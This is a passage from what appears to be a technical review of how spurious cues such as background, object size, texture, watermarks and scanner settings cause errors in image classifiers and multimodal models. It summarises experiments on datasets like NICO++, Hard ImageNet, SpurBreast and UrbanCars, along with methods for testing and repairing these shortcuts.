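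The NICO++ task was to distinguish crocodiles from lizards with a classifier trained on data where the context predicted the class. Some edits replaced the rocks behind a lizard with grass, left the lizard unchanged, and changed the classifier's prediction. This is good evidence that the context influenced the classifier. Two edits involving the animals changed more predictions than any of the three leading context edits, so the classifier also used the animals.

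Bender and colleagues then added edited pictures to the training set, keeping the original label when only the context had changed. After further training, average accuracy over the groups rose from 57% to 64%, which removed about 16% of the error (7 of 43 percentage points). The remaining error could come from contexts the extra training didn't fix or from animals that are hard to recognise.

The main problem with generative editing is that an edit can change more than intended. In a task with freight cars and passenger cars, edits meant to add rail tracks often rearranged the whole scene, and some left no car in the picture. The check on the vector doesn't catch this, because it confirms only that the chosen property changed. An edit can also change a classifier's prediction through a faint pattern that means nothing to a person.

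Comparing the pictures before and after the edit catches many of these problems. Another control is to run the edited pictures through a classifier trained without the correlation. If that classifier still predicts "lizard" but the biased one now predicts "crocodile", the context is the likely cause. If both predictions change, the edit may have altered the animal. Bender and colleagues similarly used an unbiased classifier on NICO++ to decide whether an edit had changed the animal or only its context.

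The rail tracks also affected predictions but caused few errors. Edits along that direction produced 40 verified flips, yet in photographs with tracks the classifier had misclassified only one of 28 freight cars and one of 17 passenger cars. Retraining on the edited pictures raised the average accuracy over four groups from 96.4% to 97.2%. One more correct answer in a group of 28 would raise that average by 0.9 points, so the improvement may come from a single photograph.

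### Retraining without the correlation

Retraining tests whether the classifier learned its shortcut from a correlation in the training data. The experimenter removes the correlation, retrains the network, and measures its accuracy on the original hard subset. The test photographs stay the same, so unnatural edges or faulty edits in them can't explain a change in accuracy.

One way to remove the correlation is to give every group the same total weight, as Bell and colleagues did to calculate K. Each context then has the same weight in every class, so it no longer helps to predict the label.

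Group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO) instead adjusts the weights during training, so that groups with a high loss count more:

new weight ∝ old weight × exp(η × group loss)

The constant η controls how fast the group weights change. If η is 0.01 and two groups have losses of 2.0 and 0.1, the ratio of the first group's weight to the second's grows by about 2% per step. If the losses stayed the same, this ratio would grow almost sevenfold in 100 steps.

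Neither kind of reweighting adds images, so a network can still memorise the few birds in water. Background randomisation avoids this by showing objects against many backgrounds that have no link to their class. Xiao and colleagues tested it on ImageNet-9 by training the same network on three sets of images. The table gives its accuracy on pasted test images and on backgrounds without an object, in percent:

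| Training images | Same-class backgrounds | Random-class backgrounds | Always another class's background | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 73.8 | 53.6 | 48.8 | 40.5 |
| Pasted onto same-class backgrounds | 74.4 | 51.4 | 45.4 | 41.6 |
| Pasted onto random-class backgrounds | 71.3 | 71.5 | 71.1 | 14.6 |

In the control (middle row), the training images had the same pasting flaws as those in the last row, but their backgrounds still predicted the class. Exposure to pasted images alone did not help with misleading backgrounds. Breaking the correlation raised accuracy on random-class backgrounds by 20 points over the control and made accuracy almost independent of the background. This is strong evidence that the correlation in the training data caused many of the errors.

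Accuracy on unmodified photographs fell from 86.0% to 73.2% after training with randomised backgrounds. The control network reached only 75.0% on the same photographs, so most of the loss came from training on pasted pictures rather than from randomising the backgrounds.

A recovery in accuracy is more convincing when it occurs on images where the shortcut would have caused errors. After Bender and colleagues repaired the classifier with the planted water-jet cue, its accuracy rose from 93.4% to 98.1% on images without a jet, but only from 98.8% to 99.3% on images with one. Images with a jet left less room for improvement, but the repair also removed a larger share of the errors on images without one, about 71% compared with 42%. If the boats without jets had simply been hard to see, weakening the link between jets and fireboats should have made little difference.

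### Generated backgrounds for foxes and wolves

A generator can also supply the new training backgrounds. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, from July 2026, used one on the NICO++ images of foxes and wolves. A detection program found the animal, a second program outlined it, and a generator redrew everything outside the outline as grass, a road, rock or water. The experimenters discarded results in which the detector could no longer find the animal. Adding the remaining images increased the training set from 2,006 images to 8,326.

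They first trained the network to give similar internal representations to the same animal on different backgrounds. They then trained it to classify the animals with equal group weights, followed by GroupDRO. These are the accuracies over three runs, in percent:

| Method | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.9 ± 1.8 | 90.9 ± 0.3 |
| GroupDRO alone | 76.1 ± 1.5 | 91.3 ± 0.7 |
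| Retraining the last layer (DFR) | 87.3 ± 3.9 | 93.7 ± 1.0 |
| Generated backgrounds and the full method | 87.4 ± 3.8 | 94.0 ± 0.5 |

The full method raised worst-group accuracy by 12.5 points over standard training, but we can't attribute the gain to one cue from this experiment. The training contexts only weakly predict the animal, and the test conditions are new. The method also changed the number of images, the type of training and the group weights at once.

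DFR, which retrains only a network's last layer on validation images with equally sized groups, did equally well without generated images. Here all 115 validation images came from autumn and dim light, so DFR probably improved partly by learning from the test conditions. To better test the background explanation, one could generate the same number of images with each animal's backgrounds in their original proportions, then compare the two networks.

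### When retraining does not help

If errors remain after retraining, the cue may still be their cause, for example if the retraining method didn't identify the right groups. In *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023) tested this with two versions of SpuCoSun, a dataset with four classes and 16 groups. In one version, the network learns the spurious cue quickly. In the other, the cue varies more in appearance and takes longer to learn, though the network still learns it before the core feature.

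Some methods have to guess the groups from the behaviour of a first network. JTT ("just train twice"), for example, gives extra weight to the images that this network misclassified. The table compares three such methods with group balancing, which uses the true group labels. All figures are worst-group accuracies in percent:

| Method | Source of the groups | Quickly learned cue | Slowly learned cue |
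|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 21.9 | 29.3 |
| JTT | Errors of a first network | 63.5 | 55.8 |
| SPARE | Guessed from a first network | 66.3 | 62.2 |
| EIIL | Guessed from a first network | 64.4 | 65.9 |
| Group balancing | True labels | 64.4 | 69.9 |

The slower cue reduced the accuracy of JTT and SPARE but not of EIIL. With that cue, group balancing scored 14 points higher than JTT on the same dataset. An experimenter who tried only JTT might attribute the 14 lost points to difficult images, when better group labels could have recovered them.

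Joshi and colleagues also report that every method left a larger gap between average and worst-group accuracy when the data had more groups. Their datasets had at most 16 groups, so the NICO++ versions, which have 36, may be harder still. Poor training settings may also cause failure, and in their experiments these could lower worst-group accuracy by more than 70%. In the July 2026 work, using the same learning rate for every layer lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 92.5% to 85.8%.

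A repair can also leave part of the cue in place. On CelebA, Bender and colleagues removed the direction for the person's gender from CLIP's image vectors and retrained a simple classifier of hair colour on the result. This removed 22.6% of the error, whereas training on edited pictures removed 70.6%. They suggest that CLIP represents the same property along several directions, so the classifier can still use the others after one is deleted.

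A failed repair can be misleading. In earlier results that Bender and colleagues cite, GroupDRO removed only 5.4% of the error on the crocodile-and-lizard task, and DFR removed none. Someone who had tried only DFR might have concluded that context was harmless, even though editing the context changed the classifier's predictions.

Errors can also have more than one cause. A network that stops using the background may switch to another cue, such as a second animal in the picture, and some animals are hard to recognise in any context. Errors that persist after a repair are therefore evidence against a suspected cue only if a separate check, such as a background swap, confirms that the new network no longer responds to that cue.

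### Which result supports which conclusion

| Result | Conclusion it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The hard images share a context | The context and the errors go together | Whether the context causes the errors |
| Accuracy falls after pasting onto another class's background, with no same-class control | The altered pictures are harder for the classifier | Whether the background or the pasting is responsible |
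| Accuracy is lower on other-class backgrounds than on same-class ones | The background affects predictions | How many ordinary errors it causes |
| Hard images become correct on a neutral background much more often than on a new background of the original kind | The original context caused many of these errors | Which part of the context matters |
| Cue-only images get the class label more often than similar images without the cue | The cue can trigger the label without the object | Whether it overrides a visible object of another class |
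| An edit flips the biased classifier but not an unbiased one | The biased classifier relies on something the edit changed | Whether the edit changed only the intended property |
| The hard subset recovers after retraining without the correlation, but not after matched retraining with it | The correlation in the training data caused the recovered errors | Why any remaining errors occur |
| Retraining fails, but swaps or edits still change the new network's predictions | The repair did not remove the shortcut | How much accuracy a better repair would recover |
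| Retraining fails, and well-controlled swaps and edits have no clear effect on the new network | The remaining errors probably have another cause | Whether the tests missed a small effect |

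## Which kinds of bias cause errors most reliably

Swapping, editing and retraining can show that one cue misleads one classifier, but a developer starting on a new dataset also needs to know which cues to suspect first. Ranking cues fairly requires training the same network on several cues that predict the label equally well, and few experiments do this. *MiMu* (2025), which proposes a remedy for multiple shortcuts, added watermarks to its images because existing datasets contained only single shortcuts. Most of the evidence therefore comes from studies of one or two cues. Some measure how far accuracy falls, others how often a network still predicts an object after it has been removed, and others which properties are common among the network's errors.

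### Four explanations for a low score

*Change is Hard* distinguishes four differences between training and test images, each of which can lower some group's score. The paper uses "attribute" to mean context. The table lists the four differences and the average gain in worst-group accuracy, compared with standard training, from balancing the groups while training either the final classifier layer or the layers before it.

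| Type of shift | Difference between training and test | Gain, final layer balanced | Gain, earlier layers balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | A context goes with one class in training but not in the test | +8.1 | −0.3 |
| Attribute imbalance | Some contexts are much rarer than others in training | 0.0 | +1.1 |
| Class imbalance | Some classes are much rarer than others in training | +11.9 | −0.2 |
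| Attribute generalisation | The test shows a class in a context it never had in training | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The type of bias matters because a fix for one type can be useless for another. Balancing the final layer helped with spurious correlations and class imbalance, but nothing in this comparison helped with unseen combinations.

Real datasets mix these types of bias. In the 90% version of NICO++, a failure on birds in dim light could come from three of them: darkness predicts plants, only 676 training images are dark while 2,802 are set on rock, and birds have about half as many training images as mammals. The failures on foxes and wolves in autumn and dim light come mainly from unseen contexts.

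*Change is Hard* measures the strength of a spurious correlation with normalised mutual information:

2 × I(A; Y) ÷ [H(A) + H(Y)]

Here I(A; Y) is the information that context A gives about class Y, and H is entropy. The result is 0 when context and class are unrelated and 1 when each determines the other. With two equally common classes and contexts, a correlation strength of 95% gives 0.71, but 75% gives only 0.19. Two studies of "strong" correlations can therefore differ greatly in how informative the cue is about the class.

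### Background, size and position

Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, compared the effects of object size, position and background in one experiment. They cut out the rectangle around each object in ImageNet's validation photographs and used a program to fill the gap with plausible background. Then they pasted the rectangle back at three sizes, in the centre or the top right corner, and on its own background or one from a randomly chosen class. They call the result Hard-Spurious-ImageNet.

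They tested five pretrained networks on all 1,000 classes. These are the average accuracies over the five, in percent:

| Object's share of the picture | Centre, own background | Corner, own background | Centre, random background | Corner, random background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 73.9 | 70.7 | 52.8 | 47.3 |
| 14% | 67.6 | 56.6 | 30.3 | 22.9 |
| 6% | 47.4 | 37.7 | 9.5 | 5.5 |

For a centred object, a random background lowered accuracy by 21 points at the largest object size and 38 at the smallest. Shrinking the object from 25% to 6% of the picture reduced accuracy by 26 points on its own background and 43 on a random one. Moving it to the corner reduced accuracy by only 3 to 11 points, although accuracy fell in 29 of the 30 comparisons between centre and corner.

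Object size and background interact. A smaller object leaves more of the background visible, and a misleading background causes more errors when the object is hard to see. But shrinking an object to 56 pixels across also removes detail, which would lower accuracy even on a blank background.

The background figures lack a control that uses a different photograph of the same class. A rectangle blends in better with its own photograph than with another, so the loss of 21 to 38 points is not directly comparable with the 6 to 14 points that Xiao and colleagues attributed to the background's class.

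A second version of the dataset varied how strongly the background suggests another class. It placed nine dog breeds and a turtle on backgrounds from classes that a network could often recognise with the object removed, such as snorkel, gondola and volleyball. With the object in the centre and at its largest size, average accuracy fell from 77.8% on the original backgrounds to 26.7% on the new ones. The loss was 51 points, compared with 21 in the main version, where the objects were about as easy to recognise on their original backgrounds. However, some of the new backgrounds may still have contained a ball or a boat, because the procedure removed only objects that ImageNet had marked with a box.

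Fatima and colleagues also fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on equal numbers of images from all 12 combinations of size, position and background. The drop in accuracy caused by a random background fell from 34 points to 8 for a small centred object, and from 17 points to 2 for a large one. Shrinking the object on its own background still reduced accuracy by 15 points, compared with 27 before. Fine-tuning therefore removed most of the background effect but less than half of the size effect. Some of the improvement probably came from the model adapting to pasted pictures.

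This suggests that small objects cause errors partly because they are persistently hard to classify and partly because the training data contains too few of them. ImageNet objects fill about half of the picture on average and seldom appear in corners, so the networks were pretrained on few images like the test images. In the terms of *Change is Hard*, the size effect looks more like attribute imbalance than a spurious correlation.

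The exact numbers depend heavily on the network. Two ResNet-50s in the paper have almost the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images (80.2% and 80.3%), but they scored 55.6% and 36.4% on large objects in the corner of a random background. This 19-point gap is nearly as large as the average background effect for objects of that size.

### Classes recognised by their surroundings

For a few classes, networks use the surroundings even in ordinary photographs. *Hard ImageNet* (Moayeri, Singla and Feizi, 2022) covers 15 such classes, including skis, hockey pucks, volleyballs and howler monkeys. In earlier work, annotators had examined the five internal features that contributed most to each ImageNet class in one network, and they judged all five to be spurious for these 15 classes.

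Moayeri and colleagues collected outlines of the objects in pictures, removed the objects and tested whether networks still chose the original class. A ResNet-50 with a final layer retrained for the 15 classes scored 94.3% on intact pictures. It still scored 67.4% when a neighbouring piece of the picture covered each object, compared with about 7% for guessing. A vision transformer fell from 96.8% to 81.2%. Even when choosing among all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the transformer picked the original class more than half the time, several times the rate on a comparison set of more typical classes.

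Many of the cues are co-occurring objects, such as skiers with skis, dogs with dog sleds, and the keys around a space bar. A space bar rarely appears without other keys, so a network that relies on those keys will usually be right. This reliance matters when the co-occurring object is absent, and Moayeri and colleagues found lower accuracy on images where the spurious features were weak.

They also found that the objects in these classes were smaller and less centred than typical ones, and they suggest that this leads networks to favour the context. Howler monkeys, baseball players and patios don't fit this pattern, because the first two are relatively large and central and patios take up much of the picture. Their contexts (dense foliage, a uniform playing field and garden furniture) may simply be easier to recognise.

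Fatima and colleagues looked for the same link across all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They removed the objects from the images and compared each class's remaining accuracy with the usual size and position of its objects. Classes with small, off-centre objects tended to keep more accuracy, but the correlation was weak, so small size makes reliance on context more likely but not certain. Hard ImageNet can't be used to estimate how common this reliance is, because its 15 classes are the extreme 1.5% of ImageNet.

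### Objects outside their usual context

Madras and Zemel (2021), in *Identifying and Benchmarking Natural Out-of-Context Prediction Problems*, searched for natural photographs in which context and object disagree. They used COCO-Stuff, a collection with outlines for both objects and surroundings, and trained networks to decide whether a given object is present. For an object Y and a possible cue C, they calculated the average of

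area of C − area of Y

over the training images that contain Y, with areas as shares of the picture. If the average exceeds 0.05, C counts as a strong context cue. Roads are such a cue for cars, dining tables for bowls and grass for cows. Area stands in for ease of detection here, on the assumption that larger things are easier to detect.

A hard positive contains the object but little or none of its usual context, such as a car without a road. A hard negative contains the context but not the object, such as a dining table without a bowl. Madras and Zemel built the NOOCH suite from the 12 tasks, out of 171 possible ones, where hard examples raised the loss most. The table shows six of these tasks and the totals. Its last column is the share of hard positives that a network with standard training missed.

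| Object | Hard positives | Hard negatives | All positives | Hard positives missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1,539 | 949 | 2,585 | 44% |
| Bowl | 944 | 1,084 | 1,463 | 58% |
| Airplane | 258 | 3,622 | 635 | 14% |
| Cow | 194 | 2,360 | 445 | 36% |
| Tie | 136 | 6,347 | 778 | 83% |
| Kite | 55 | 6,725 | 451 | 39% |
| All 12 tasks | 5,324 | 47,270 | 12,057 | 50% (average of tasks) |

About 44% of all positives are hard, so objects often appear outside their usual context in these tasks. Miss rates range from 14% for airplanes to 83% for ties.

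Hard negatives caused far fewer errors. The network wrongly detected a car in 12% of them and a cow in only 1%. Context thus seems to cause more errors when it is missing than when it appears without the object, but class imbalance explains part of the difference. Cows appear in fewer than 2% of the test images, and a network trained on such data tends to predict "no cow" in uncertain cases.

Giving the rarer answer more weight in training, without using any context labels, cut the average miss rate on hard positives from 50% to 24%. But it hardly improved the network's ability to rank images with the object above images without it. On hard examples, the area under the curve rose only from 0.865 to 0.870, compared with 0.984 on easy examples under standard training. The reweighting mainly made the network more likely to predict that the object was present. The remaining gap between 0.870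 and 0.984 is therefore better evidence than the miss rate that unusual context makes the task harder.

This still doesn't prove that context alone causes the errors. One hard positive shows the inside of an airplane, and it counts as hard because no sky is visible. But that is also an unusual view of an airplane, which would probably be difficult to classify with any background.

The definition of "out of context" also affects the answer. Madras and Zemel tried another definition, which counts an image as out of context if its captions differ from the average caption for that object. Out-of-context bowls were then harder to recognise than under the previous definition (0.642 instead of 0.749), while ties were easier (0.822 instead of 0.742). But on nearly all 171 tasks, out-of-context images had a higher than average loss under both definitions, so the general pattern does not depend on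 the selection of the 12.

### Scanner settings and watermarks

Some cues come from how an image was made or collected. *SpurBreast* (Won, De Neve and colleagues, 2025) tested several of these with breast MRI scans from a collection of more than 900 patients. The task was to tell scan slices that contain a tumour from those that do not. For each property tested, all the training slices with tumours came from patients with one value of the property, and all those without tumours came from patients with another. Each property therefore perfectly predicted the label in training. The test patients were chosen at random, so the link was absent there.

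| Property linked to the label | Test accuracy, ResNet-50 | Test accuracy, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| None (150 training patients) | 77% | 79% |
| Type of surgery | 74% | 77% |
| Ethnicity | 72% | 71% |
| Menopause status | 71% | 69% |
| Magnetic field strength | 52% | 55% |
| Vertical flip | 52% | 52% |

When the cue was field strength or orientation, both networks scored close to 50%, the score for total reliance on the shortcut. This held in ten repetitions with different patients.

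The detailed results for the flipped images fit the same explanation. The paper reports 0.04 and 0.05 as "positive predictive value" and 1.00 as "negative predictive value". Throughout the test results, each pair of these values averages to the overall accuracy, so they are probably the accuracies on slices with and without tumours, respectively. If so, the networks trained with the flip labelled about 95% of the tumour slices as healthy.

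This is the closest thing to a matched comparison of many cues. All five properties were perfectly predictive, so predictivity cannot explain why two of them misled the networks much more than the others did. The difference is probably due to how easily a network can extract each property. People would have judged that poorly, since images from the two field strengths look the same to the eye.

Some of the weaker cues still had an effect. When the bias was in ethnicity or menopause status, the ResNet-50 scored 85% on validation images that shared the bias but 71% to 72% on the test. With type of surgery, it did slightly better on the test than on validation, so it probably did not use that cue. The training sets also differed in size, from 4,974 slices for ethnicity to 24,138 for the flip, so small differences between properties mean little.

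Won and colleagues examined more than 100 properties but reported only these five, which they chose as interesting and relevant. Many of the others had too few patients or too many missing values. Their results therefore can't show what proportion of scan properties would mislead a network.

A watermark is a similar trace in web photographs. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) noticed that many ImageNet training pictures of cartons have a watermark of Chinese characters across the middle. When they added a similar transparent watermark to every validation image, accuracy on cartons rose by 8 to 52 points in all 19 models they list. No carton picture in the validation set originally had such a watermark, so the increase is strong evidence that the models had learned to link it with cartons.

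The accompanying fall in overall accuracy is weaker evidence. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell 26.7 points, from 76.1% to 49.4%, but the average probability of "carton" rose by less than 8 points, so the carton shortcut probably explains less than a third of the fall. The characters may also have hidden part of the object or disturbed the network in other ways.

### Texture, colour and lighting

The studies above begin with a suspected cue. Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022), in *ImageNet-X*, began with ordinary images instead. For each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, an annotator compared it with three typical images of its class and marked which of 16 factors made it different. For each factor, the researchers then calculated

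error ratio = error rate on images with the factor ÷ error rate on all images

In a comparison of 2,200 models based on the most important factor for each image, differences in texture, subcategory (such as an unusual breed) and blocking by another object were associated with the most errors. For one vision transformer with 84% accuracy, the error rates for these factors were 2.02 to 2.11 times its overall error rate. Most models did comparatively well on images that differed in background, pose, colour or brightness.

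ImageNet-X shows that ordinary variation in backgrounds is fairly harmless. Its annotators mark the background as different if a dog stands on a carpet instead of a lawn, though neither setting may suggest another class. This is consistent with the large background effects in pasted pictures, because those pictures use misleading backgrounds taken from another class.

A factor with a high ratio can still account for few errors. Texture was the main difference in only 283 images. The transformer would get roughly 95 of them wrong at about twice the average error rate, out of some 8,000 errors in total. Background was the main difference in 14,743 images, which would include about 1,180 errors even at half the average error rate.

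Youbi Idrissi and colleagues also found that ImageNet's labels are least accurate for the same factors on which the best models do badly, which is another possible explanation for the ratios. An unusual breed may be hard for both the annotators and the network, and some of the "errors" may be correct answers. All of this can happen without a shortcut, and a rare texture or breed is most naturally a case of attribute imbalance.

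Whether networks prefer texture to shape is a separate question, and experimenters usually study it with pictures in which the two conflict. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues combined the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline with an elephant's skin. Networks trained on ImageNet more often chose the class of the texture, while people more often chose the shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) describes the standard test, which has 1,280 such pictures and scores a network by

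shape bias = correct shape answers ÷ (correct shape answers + correct texture answers)

The shape bias score leaves out every picture where the network chose neither the shape nor the texture. A network that chose the shape 100 times, the texture 300 times and something else 880 times would have a shape bias of 25%, based on less than a third of the pictures. The same paper shows examples where shape and texture are not cleanly separated.

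Even a perfect version of this test would reveal little about ordinary errors. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) points out that it measures which cue a network follows when shape and texture conflict, not how much the network needs each one when they agree. Small changes to the pictures also affect the result. In *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022), removing pictures with incomplete shapes made no significant difference at first, but it raised the preference for shape by 8.5% once the experimenters had masked the texture outside the object.

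*On the Influence of Shape, Texture and Color for Learning Semantic Segmentation* (2024) trained separate networks on single cues for a related task, labelling every pixel of a scene. Neither shape nor texture was clearly better for learning, and networks trained on shape and colour together did surprisingly well. The experiment shows what a network can learn from a given cue, but it doesn't show which cue a network would rely on if all of them were available.

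There is even less evidence on lighting and season. In ImageNet-X, darkness was the main difference in 123 images and brightness in 45. Most models did well on these images, although the vision transformer's mistakes on clothing and household goods were associated with darkness. Yang and colleagues included autumn among the NICO++ contexts that could influence a network after very few training images. Neither result shows how large the effect of a common bias in lighting or season is, and no one has used a control model to separate the effect of darkness as a cue from that of darkness hiding the object.

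### Cues in competition

When several cues are present, a network may use one and neglect another. In *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019), networks could solve a task with either a simple pattern or a set of symbols. When both cues were equally present, they favoured the simple pattern, which they could learn in far fewer passes through the data. The networks also used the symbols when the experimenters made that pattern unreliable. This agrees with the evidence that predictivity and ease of learning together influence which cues a network uses.

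Li and colleagues built UrbanCars to study two competing cues, the background and a second object. Each cue matches the type of car in 95% of the training images, independently of the other. So both match in 90.25% of the images, only one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%, or about 20 of the 8,000.

Worst-group accuracy mostly reflects images where both the background and the second object are unusual, so Li and colleagues instead measured three drops in accuracy: when only the background is unusual, when only the second object is, and when both are. They found that methods that reduced reliance on one cue often increased reliance on the other, and compared this to Whac-A-Mole. Image augmentation can have similar side effects. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found that randomly changing the colours of training images made networks less sensitive to colour but more sensitive to an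 object's pose.

A calculation shows why such side effects are hard to avoid. An urban background appears with 95% of urban cars and 5% of country cars, so it favours the label "urban" by 19 to 1. An urban object favours it by the same ratio. If both cues are misleading, together they favour the wrong label by 361 to 1. If only one is misleading, they cancel out and the prediction depends on the car itself.

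If a repair makes the network ignore the background completely, accuracy improves on pictures with two misleading cues, because the odds against the right answer fall from 361:1 to 19:1. But accuracy falls on pictures with a usual background and a misleading object, because the background no longer offsets the object. This happens even though the network gives the object no more weight than before. A wider gap for the second cue therefore does not always mean that the network relies on it more.

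*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) proves a similar result for a simplified linear model. As training removes more of the shortcuts, accuracy in the worst group never falls, but accuracy in individual groups can. Experiments with deep networks showed the same pattern. In the linear model, searching for the most influential cues also finds them in order of prominence, so a weaker shortcut may be found only after a stronger one is fixed.

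In UrbanCars, the background and the co-occurring object predict the label equally well, but the dataset does not control for how easily a network can extract each cue. The background surrounds the whole car, while the object stands to one side, so any difference between their accuracy gaps could come from area instead of the kind of cue. Ranking backgrounds against co-occurring objects would require an experiment that also varied their size.

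### Whether background, object or class matters most

Three answers have support, and they conflict less than they seem to. Background has the best evidence as a cause of errors. All five networks in Hard-Spurious-ImageNet lost accuracy on random backgrounds at every size, and better-controlled experiments by Xiao and colleagues and by Bersch and colleagues support the same conclusion. This evidence is plentiful partly because researchers find background the easiest cue to cut out and replace. However, Xiao and colleagues could attribute only about a fifth of one network's errors on unaltered photographs to background.

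Objects that are hard to recognize seem to cause errors even without a spurious correlation. After fine-tuning on all combinations removed the correlation, the ResNet-50 still lost much more accuracy from a smaller object than from a random background. Blocked objects and unusual breeds are also associated with errors across thousands of models. Difficulty could be the main cause of ordinary mistakes and background the main cause of systematic ones, because a hard-to-see object produces a predictable error only if something else in the picture suggests another class.

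Differences between classes are large in every study that reports them. For example, networks recognise howler monkeys by the foliage, and one network mostly misses ties outside their usual context. An average over 1,000 classes can therefore be a poor guide to any one of them. The two general answers still help in choosing what to test first: cues that cover much of the picture and closely follow the label, in classes whose objects are small or partly hidden. SpurBreast shows why tests should not be limited to cues a person would notice.

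The confidence ratings below refer to whether the cue causes errors, not to how common it is.

| Cue | Effect | Design | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background scene | Random backgrounds cost 21 to 38 points for centred objects | Fatima and colleagues: pasted objects, 1,000 classes, five networks, no same-class control | High, because better-controlled swaps agree on the direction |
| Co-occurring object | A transformer still chose the original class in over half of the pictures after removal of the object | Moayeri and colleagues: 15 classes selected for strong cues, two networks | High for reliance, moderate for errors in ordinary photographs |
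| Object size | Shrinking the object cost 26 points on its own background and 43 on a random one | Fatima and colleagues: same pasted objects, with loss of detail at small sizes | High for errors, low for size as a spurious correlation |
| Object position | Moving the object to a corner cost 3 to 11 points | Fatima and colleagues: one corner only, five networks | Moderate |
| Texture and colour | Unusual texture went with about twice the average error rate in one transformer; colour differences went with few errors | Youbi Idrissi and colleagues: annotated photographs, no intervention, possible label errors | Low |
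| Lighting and season | No reliable estimate | Youbi Idrissi and colleagues: 168 images with lighting as the main difference; season tested only as a rare cue in NICO++ | Low |
| Acquisition conditions | Field strength lowered accuracy to 52% to 55%, from 77% to 79% without a planted cue | Won and colleagues: one medical task, two networks, cue perfectly linked to the label, ten repetitions | High for a perfect correlation, unknown for weaker ones |

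## Testing pretrained and multimodal models

Most studies of failures on NICO++ fine-tune a ResNet-50 on a biased training set whose composition is known. Models such as CLIP learn from hundreds of millions of captioned web images. Multimodal language models, which answer questions about pictures, often use an image encoder trained this way. People who test these models did not choose the training images and usually can't inspect them.

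### What web-scale pretraining changes

Without the training images, nobody can count how often grass appears with birds, so the correlation strength is unknown. If the captions are public, word counts are a rough substitute. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) uses pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) ÷ (P(a) × P(b))]

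Here P(a, b) is the probability that both words occur together. PMI is zero if they occur together only as often as chance predicts. For CLIP models trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned images, PMI correlated almost perfectly with accuracy on generated pictures of concept pairs (r = 0.97). Accuracy differed by 14% between the pictures with the highest and lowest 5% of PMI values. The correlation was weaker for multimodal models built on CLIP, at 0.70 and 0.62 on two question-answering benchmarks. A caption for a photograph of a cow may not mention the grass, so word counts from captions probably miss many background cues.

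*OODBench* (2026) points out that older tests of unfamiliar images assumed a fixed list of classes, an assumption that no longer holds for vision-language models. CLIP chooses among whatever sentences the experimenter supplies, so the wording is part of the test. *From What to How* (2025) found CLIP failures caused by ambiguous words such as "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine.

The simplest way to test a multimodal model without a class list is to ask it a yes-or-no question about one object. The experimenter then has to measure both how often the model misses an object that is present and how often it reports one that is absent, which researchers call hallucination. Measuring only misses would give a perfect score to a model that always answers "yes".

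Finally, the model may have seen the test images during training. NICO++, ImageNet and COCO are all public, and training on their photographs could raise accuracy by an unknown amount. Testing with new photographs reduces this risk. Asking two questions about the same photograph doesn't remove it, but the model's prior exposure to the image is the same for both questions.

Testing a pretrained or multimodal model therefore requires changes to the procedure used for a NICO++ classifier. The experimenter starts from a suspected cue and collects four kinds of images: the object with the cue, the object without it, the cue alone, and neither. The experimenter then asks the model the same questions about each image, in several wordings. Training a control model without the correlation is rarely possible at this scale, so the best available way to check whether the cue causes the model's answers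 is to edit it into or out of the same photograph.

The experimenter can also freeze an image encoder and train a small classifier on its features, using data with a chosen bias. This measures how easily the features support a new shortcut, whereas testing the model without further training measures the links it learned in pretraining.

### How SpurLens finds cues

*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) automates the search for spurious cues in multimodal models. For each object, GPT-4 lists up to 32 things that often appear with it. Filters then remove parts of the object, such as a laptop's screen, and things that are hard to detect, such as sunlight.

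A detection program, OWLv2, looks for each remaining cue in every image. An image's score for a cue is the program's highest confidence in any detection of it, or zero if there is none. SpurLens ranks the images by this score and keeps the K highest and K lowest, where K is 100 for COCO and 50 for the other datasets. The model under test then answers three versions of the question "is this object in the picture?" about each image. For images that contain the object,

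recognition gap = share of "yes" answers with the cue − share of "yes" answers without it

The hallucination gap is the same difference for images that don't contain the object. For each object, SpurLens reports the cue with the largest gap. These are the averages over COCO's objects, in percent:

| Model | Recognised, cue present | Recognised, cue absent | Hallucinated, cue present | Hallucinated, cue absent |
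|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct | 95.3 | 80.1 | 13.5 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.9 | 86.4 | 6.8 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct | 95.0 | 80.0 | 18.1 | 3.8 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-mistral-7B | 95.6 | 79.6 | 21.8 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0 | 67.6 | 11.2 | 1.4 |

Recognition gaps were 6 to 15 points on Hard ImageNet and 7 to 18 points on 100 classes from ordinary ImageNet. As Hosseini and colleagues note, the table can't be used to rank the models, because SpurLens looks for strong cues but may not find the strongest one for each model.

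The ratios between hallucination rates are also easy to misread, and the difference in percentage points is more informative. Qwen3.5 had the highest ratio of the five models, reporting absent COCO objects about 23 times as often when the cue was present, but it had the lowest hallucination rate in both columns.

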